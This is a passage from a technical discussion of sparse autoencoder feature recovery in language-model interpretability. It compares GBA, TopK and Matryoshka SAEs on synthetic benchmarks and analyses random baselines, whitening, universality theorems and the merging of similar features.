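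The activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B have 1,536 dimensions, so superposition would mean at least 1,537 features. In that case, at most about 16 per cent of the features were recovered with this accuracy in both runs. Each run could have recovered more than that if the two runs recovered different features. For example, if each had independently recovered 40 per cent, they would have shared 16 per cent. With 65,536 features, the shared portion would be at most 0.37 per cent, which corresponds to 6 per cent for each run if the runs were independent.

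The theorem guarantees every feature a matching latent, with a cosine close to 1. So either the data violate its conditions, or the practical algorithm with 66,000 latents falls far short of the theorem's version. This undermines the argument that success on language models shows the method is robust to non-Gaussian features. It isn't evidence against a Gaussian V in particular, because the conditions on H and the required width aren't met either.

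The limit depends heavily on the required accuracy. Paulo and Belrose counted 42 per cent of latents as shared on Pythia-160M, but they used a threshold of 0.7 and a different model. Many latents may represent roughly the same feature in each run without having the same direction.

Low agreement between runs can reveal that recovery failed, but high agreement wouldn't prove that it succeeded. If the training objective favours a blend of a general feature and a special case, every run could learn the same blend.

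### Simulations that change the coefficients

In a simulation from June 2025, Chen and colleagues varied how often features occur together. They used 256 Gaussian features in 48 dimensions, with three features per token and 2,048 latents. The recovery rate fell sharply as the largest co-occurrence, ρ₂, approached 1/√n, where n is the number of features. This limit is 6.25 per cent here. Below it, many latents had a clear peak in their cosine similarity with a true feature, but the peak had disappeared at the limit. The feature matrix V was Gaussian throughout, so a Gaussian V isn't enough for recovery.

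Unequal frequencies are easier to handle. With 384 features in 100 dimensions, Chen and colleagues made half of the features rarer than the other half while keeping the average frequency fixed. A version of the algorithm with a single target frequency recovered fewer features as the imbalance grew. GBA with four target frequencies did much better than this version once the rare features were less than 30% as frequent as the common ones.

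In another simulation, half of the tokens contained 3 features and the other half contained 20, drawn from 128 random directions in 42 dimensions. Each feature was present in about 9 per cent of tokens. Every SAE had 8,192 latents.

| Method | Features matched above 0.9 | Features matched above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GBA, target frequencies from 0.1 to 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GBA, target frequencies from 0.1 to 1% | 3.9% | 38.3% |
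| TopK, K = 20 | 98.4% | 100% |
| TopK, K = 30 | 24.2% | 98.4% |
| TopK, K = 50 | 23.4% | 94.5% |

GBA recovered every feature when its target frequencies included the true one. When the highest target was 1 per cent, about a ninth of the true frequency, it matched only 5 of the 128 features above 0.9. This agrees with the theory, in which p can't be far below f. The outcome depends heavily on the target frequencies even when the feature directions are as random as the theorem assumes. For language models, Chen and colleagues recommend setting the highest target at 50 per cent, the rate at which untrained latents with zero bias are active.

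The same data exceed the theorem's co-occurrence limit of 1/√128, or 8.8 per cent. When one feature is present, any other given feature is also present about 13 per cent of the time. GBA still recovered every feature, so ρ₂ alone doesn't determine whether recovery fails.

A likely reason is that all pairs of features occur together equally often in these data, so no pair stands out. In the co-occurrence simulation, with three features per token, the average pair can have a co-occurrence of only 0.8 per cent, so at the limit some pairs occurred together about eight times as often as the average. A latent can more easily learn such a pair as a unit. The SAEs also differed in width and target frequencies, which could explain part of the contrast. If this first explanation is right, hierarchies should be especially harmful, because pairs like "dog" and "labrador" stand out from other pairs.

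### A benchmark with correlations and hierarchies

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, combines hierarchies and unequal frequencies with random correlations between features. Special cases of the same general concept exclude each other, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird, and a special case activates more strongly when its general concept does. The feature directions remain close to random, so the benchmark tests recovery when H is realistic and V is roughly Gaussian.

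Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million synthetic activation vectors. They treated each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it and computed its F1 score. The Matryoshka SAE did best, with an average of about 0.88. Its first few latents must reconstruct the input without the rest, which encourages it to learn general features first. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. The activation vectors therefore contained enough information to detect these features almost perfectly, but the SAEs, which were trained without labels, did not learn to use all of it.

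Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE designs and training are the bottleneck, since the benchmark's features are linear by construction. This is convincing for SAEs with 4,096 latents. But that is too few to represent 16,384 features separately, and Chen and colleagues' theorem requires far more latents than features. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how a much wider SAE would do on the same data.

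An SAE that is too narrow has a reason to mix correlated features, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call hedging, following earlier work by Chanin and others. Suppose two rare, perpendicular features have strength 1, and the second appears in half of the tokens that contain the first and nowhere else. The SAE has one latent for both. The direction that reconstructs these tokens best, assuming a bias of zero and an output scale of one, is the top eigenvector of

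| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

where each entry is the average product of the two strengths over these tokens. This eigenvector has a cosine of only 0.85 with feature 1. If the second feature appeared in a fifth of the tokens instead, the cosine would be 0.97. The error comes entirely from H and the shortage of latents, because the features themselves don't overlap.

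The results of varying the benchmark fit this account. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for most types of SAE but slightly lowered their F1 scores. Making feature strengths more variable improved the match between latents and true directions, as we would expect from Chen and colleagues' theorem, since a feature that is sometimes very strong is easier to find. It also lowered F1 scores, because a feature is hard to tell from interference when it appears weakly.

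A Matching Pursuit SAE selects latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, this SAE explained more variance but matched the true features less well. Its more flexible encoder could use chance overlaps between features to reconstruct the data. An SAE can therefore get better at reconstruction while recovering the features less accurately, even when the feature directions are nearly random.

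*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark with its own training settings. It measured feature match by taking the highest cosine similarity between true and learned directions for each feature, then averaging over features.

| Type of SAE | Explained variance, K = 20 | Feature match, K = 20 | Explained variance, K = 100 | Feature match, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
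| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

At K = 100, BatchTopK explained 89 per cent of the variance with an average match of only 0.49. The Matryoshka SAE, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found to be the best at recovering features, came last. The two studies used different measures and settings, so both rankings could be right. The match ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 on data from one benchmark with nearly random features. Since poor results are common even when features are close to Gaussian, a poor result on a language model is weak evidence that its features are far from Gaussian.

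### Random baselines

An SAE that has learned nothing can still score well on some tests, so researchers need to know what such an SAE would score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to compare 35 trained SAEs with three controls, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. One of the random SAEs has thresholds tuned to keep about 25 latents active, the same as the trained SAE on which the controls are based. The paper also includes an oracle whose decoder contains the first 4,096 true features and whose encoder returns their exact strengths. A reliable test should rank the oracle first and the random and shuffled SAEs last.

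*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training three partly random baselines alongside any new type of SAE, with the same data and settings. One has a decoder with fixed random directions, another a fixed random encoder, and the third a decoder that can move only a limited distance from its random starting point. If a baseline matches the fully trained SAE on some measure, that measure can't show that training found meaningful directions.

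Gaussian surrogates, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, serve as a control. No SAE can recover true features from exactly Gaussian data, so its score on the surrogates is a baseline for its score on the real data. A transformer with random weights is a less extreme control. Its activations still reflect which words occur together in the text, but the model has learned no concepts.

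An SAE with random directions can explain a surprisingly large share of the variance in pure noise. Suppose the noise is spread equally over the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, with variance 1 in each coordinate, and the SAE has 66,000 fixed random directions of length one. The inner product of a data vector with each direction is then a standard normal draw. The SAE keeps the 309 largest, which all exceed about 2.6 and have an average square of about 8.6.

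Each active latent contributes its inner product times its direction. The component of their sum along the data vector is S times that vector, where

S = 309 × 8.6 / 2,304 ≈ 1.15

The rest of the sum is nearly random, with a squared length about S times that of the data vector. With the best common output scale, 1/(1 + S), the SAE explains S/(1 + S) of the variance, or about 53 per cent, even though the data have no features and only one number was trained.

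The GBA SAE explained 90 per cent of the variance on Gemma 2 2B, clearly more than the 53 per cent baseline. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and random directions chosen to match that spread would explain more than the baseline does. The fair baseline is therefore higher, and only part of the 90 per cent can count as evidence of recovered features.

The floor for feature match is much lower. If 4,096 latents had random directions in the 768 dimensions of SynthSAEBench, the closest latent to a given feature would have a cosine of about 0.13 with it. Even the lowest scores in the table are well above that, so those SAEs learned something about the true features.

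### What whitening could repair

By equalising the variance across directions, whitening may bring a non-Gaussian V closer to what the theorem assumes. Suppose the strengths of different features are uncorrelated and feature i has a strength with variance qᵢ. The covariance of the activations is then

Σ = q₁v₁ᵀv₁ + … + qₙvₙᵀvₙ

Let uᵢ = √qᵢ · vᵢΣ^(−1/2) be feature i after whitening, scaled by its typical strength. The matrices uᵢᵀuᵢ sum to the identity, so the squared inner products of all pairs, including each feature with itself, sum to d. The argument behind the Welch bound shows that this is the smallest possible total for vectors whose squared lengths sum to d. Whitening therefore minimises the average squared overlap between features, weighted by their variance.

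Whitening does much less for small groups of similar features. In the running example, a single feature accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variance along its own direction, so whitening has little effect on a pair that happens to be close. A larger group that shares a direction adds more variance along it, which whitening reduces.

| Group of similar features | Cosine before whitening | Cosine after whitening |
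|---|---|---|
| 2 features | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 100 features | 0.152 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 features | 0.152 | 0.04 |

These calculations assume that the groups are added to an otherwise Gaussian V and that features occur independently. If the members of a group tend to occur together, they add more variance along their shared direction, and whitening reduces their overlap further. Whitening can therefore remove broad structure from V, but it leaves close pairs almost unchanged.

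Whitening also changes which errors matter in training. An SAE trained on the original activations of Qwen3-8B can achieve a low loss by reproducing just the two directions that hold nearly all the variance. After whitening, those two directions hold only 2/4,096 of the variance. But directions that originally had little variance may contain mostly noise, and whitening gives that noise as much weight in the loss as everything else. The model X = HV has no noise term, so we can't use the recovery theory to tell which effect is larger.

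### Universality theorems

Results proved for Gaussian matrices often hold for other random matrices, a phenomenon called universality. In compressed sensing with large Gaussian matrices, basis pursuit almost always succeeds up to a certain number of nonzero entries in the signal and almost always fails beyond it. In extensive experiments published in 2009, Donoho and Tanner found nearly the same threshold for several other kinds of random matrix. Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari, and later Oymak and Tropp, proved versions of this result for matrices with independent entries whose tails aren't too heavy.

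Proofs of universality usually replace the entries of the matrix one at a time with Gaussian entries of the same mean and variance. A single entry has little influence on the result, and because the mean and variance match, the largest effects of each replacement cancel on average. The remaining effects are so small that, when the matrix is large, even 100 million replacements together have a negligible effect.

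This makes it plausible that the recovery theorem would also hold if the entries of V were independent random signs. The methods are also connected, because Chen and colleagues take their Gaussian conditioning technique partly from Bayati and Montanari's work on compressed sensing. But the universality theorems are about recovering codes when the matrix is known, and a proof for SAE training would have to track latents whose weights come to depend on V.

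The larger obstacle is that the replacement argument needs independent entries. If the features for the twelve months form a circle, eleven of them largely determine the twelfth. Replacing their entries with independent Gaussian ones would destroy the circle and the overlaps that affect recovery. The argument can sometimes work with Gaussian entries that have the same correlations as the original ones, but the recovery theorem doesn't cover the resulting structured Gaussian matrix. The usual theorems also require the code to be independent of the matrix, but in a trained model the directions of features may depend on how often they occur together.

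Part of the Gaussian behaviour in the proof comes from the random initialization rather than from V. A latent's starting weights are a random point on the unit sphere, so their inner product with any fixed feature of length √d is approximately a standard normal draw for any V. If two features have a cosine of c, their inner products with the starting weights have a correlation of c. A structured V therefore leaves the distribution of each inner product approximately unchanged, but makes latents that start close to one feature more likely to start close to its neighbours.

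### Two features with similar directions

During training with the theorem's simplified algorithm, a latent aligned with one feature can also be activated by that feature's close neighbours. In the running example with three features per token, a latent that points exactly along a feature receives an input of 22.6 from that feature when it is present. A second feature whose cosine with the first is c contributes 22.6c. If the bias is −3.54, the second feature can activate the latent on its own once c exceeds 3.54/22.6, or about 0.16.

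Above this limit, tokens with the second feature start to pull the latent away from the first. Suppose c is 0.3 and the two features are equally common and never occur together. With the large learning rate that the theorem requires, a latent that starts exactly on the first feature drifts away from it, and its cosine with that feature falls to 0.98 after one update, 0.93 after two and 0.89 after three. The latent ends halfway between the two features, with a cosine of 0.81 to each, so the algorithm has merged them into one.

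This almost never happens with a Gaussian V. In the running example, fewer than one pair of features on average would have a cosine above the limit. With fewer dimensions, the chance overlaps between features grow, but the limit rises in the same proportion because each feature contributes less to the latent's input. The informal-language latents, with an average cosine of 0.152, would be right at the limit, and pairs with a higher cosine would exceed it.

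Two properties of GBA could prevent merging. First, a merged latent is active about twice as often as one that has learned a single feature, so GBA may lower its bias until one of the two features no longer activates it. Second, once another latent has learned one of the features, that feature largely disappears from the reconstruction error and stops attracting the merged latent. It is an open question whether this is enough for features that also occur together.

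The published simulations do little to test the Gaussian assumption. In the co-occurrence experiment of Chen and colleagues, the recovery threshold of 0.946 suggests that the closest two features had a cosine of about 0.55. With 48 dimensions and a target frequency of 1 per cent, the limit was about 0.58, so even the closest pair was below it. A test would require placing some pairs well above the limit while leaving H unchanged.
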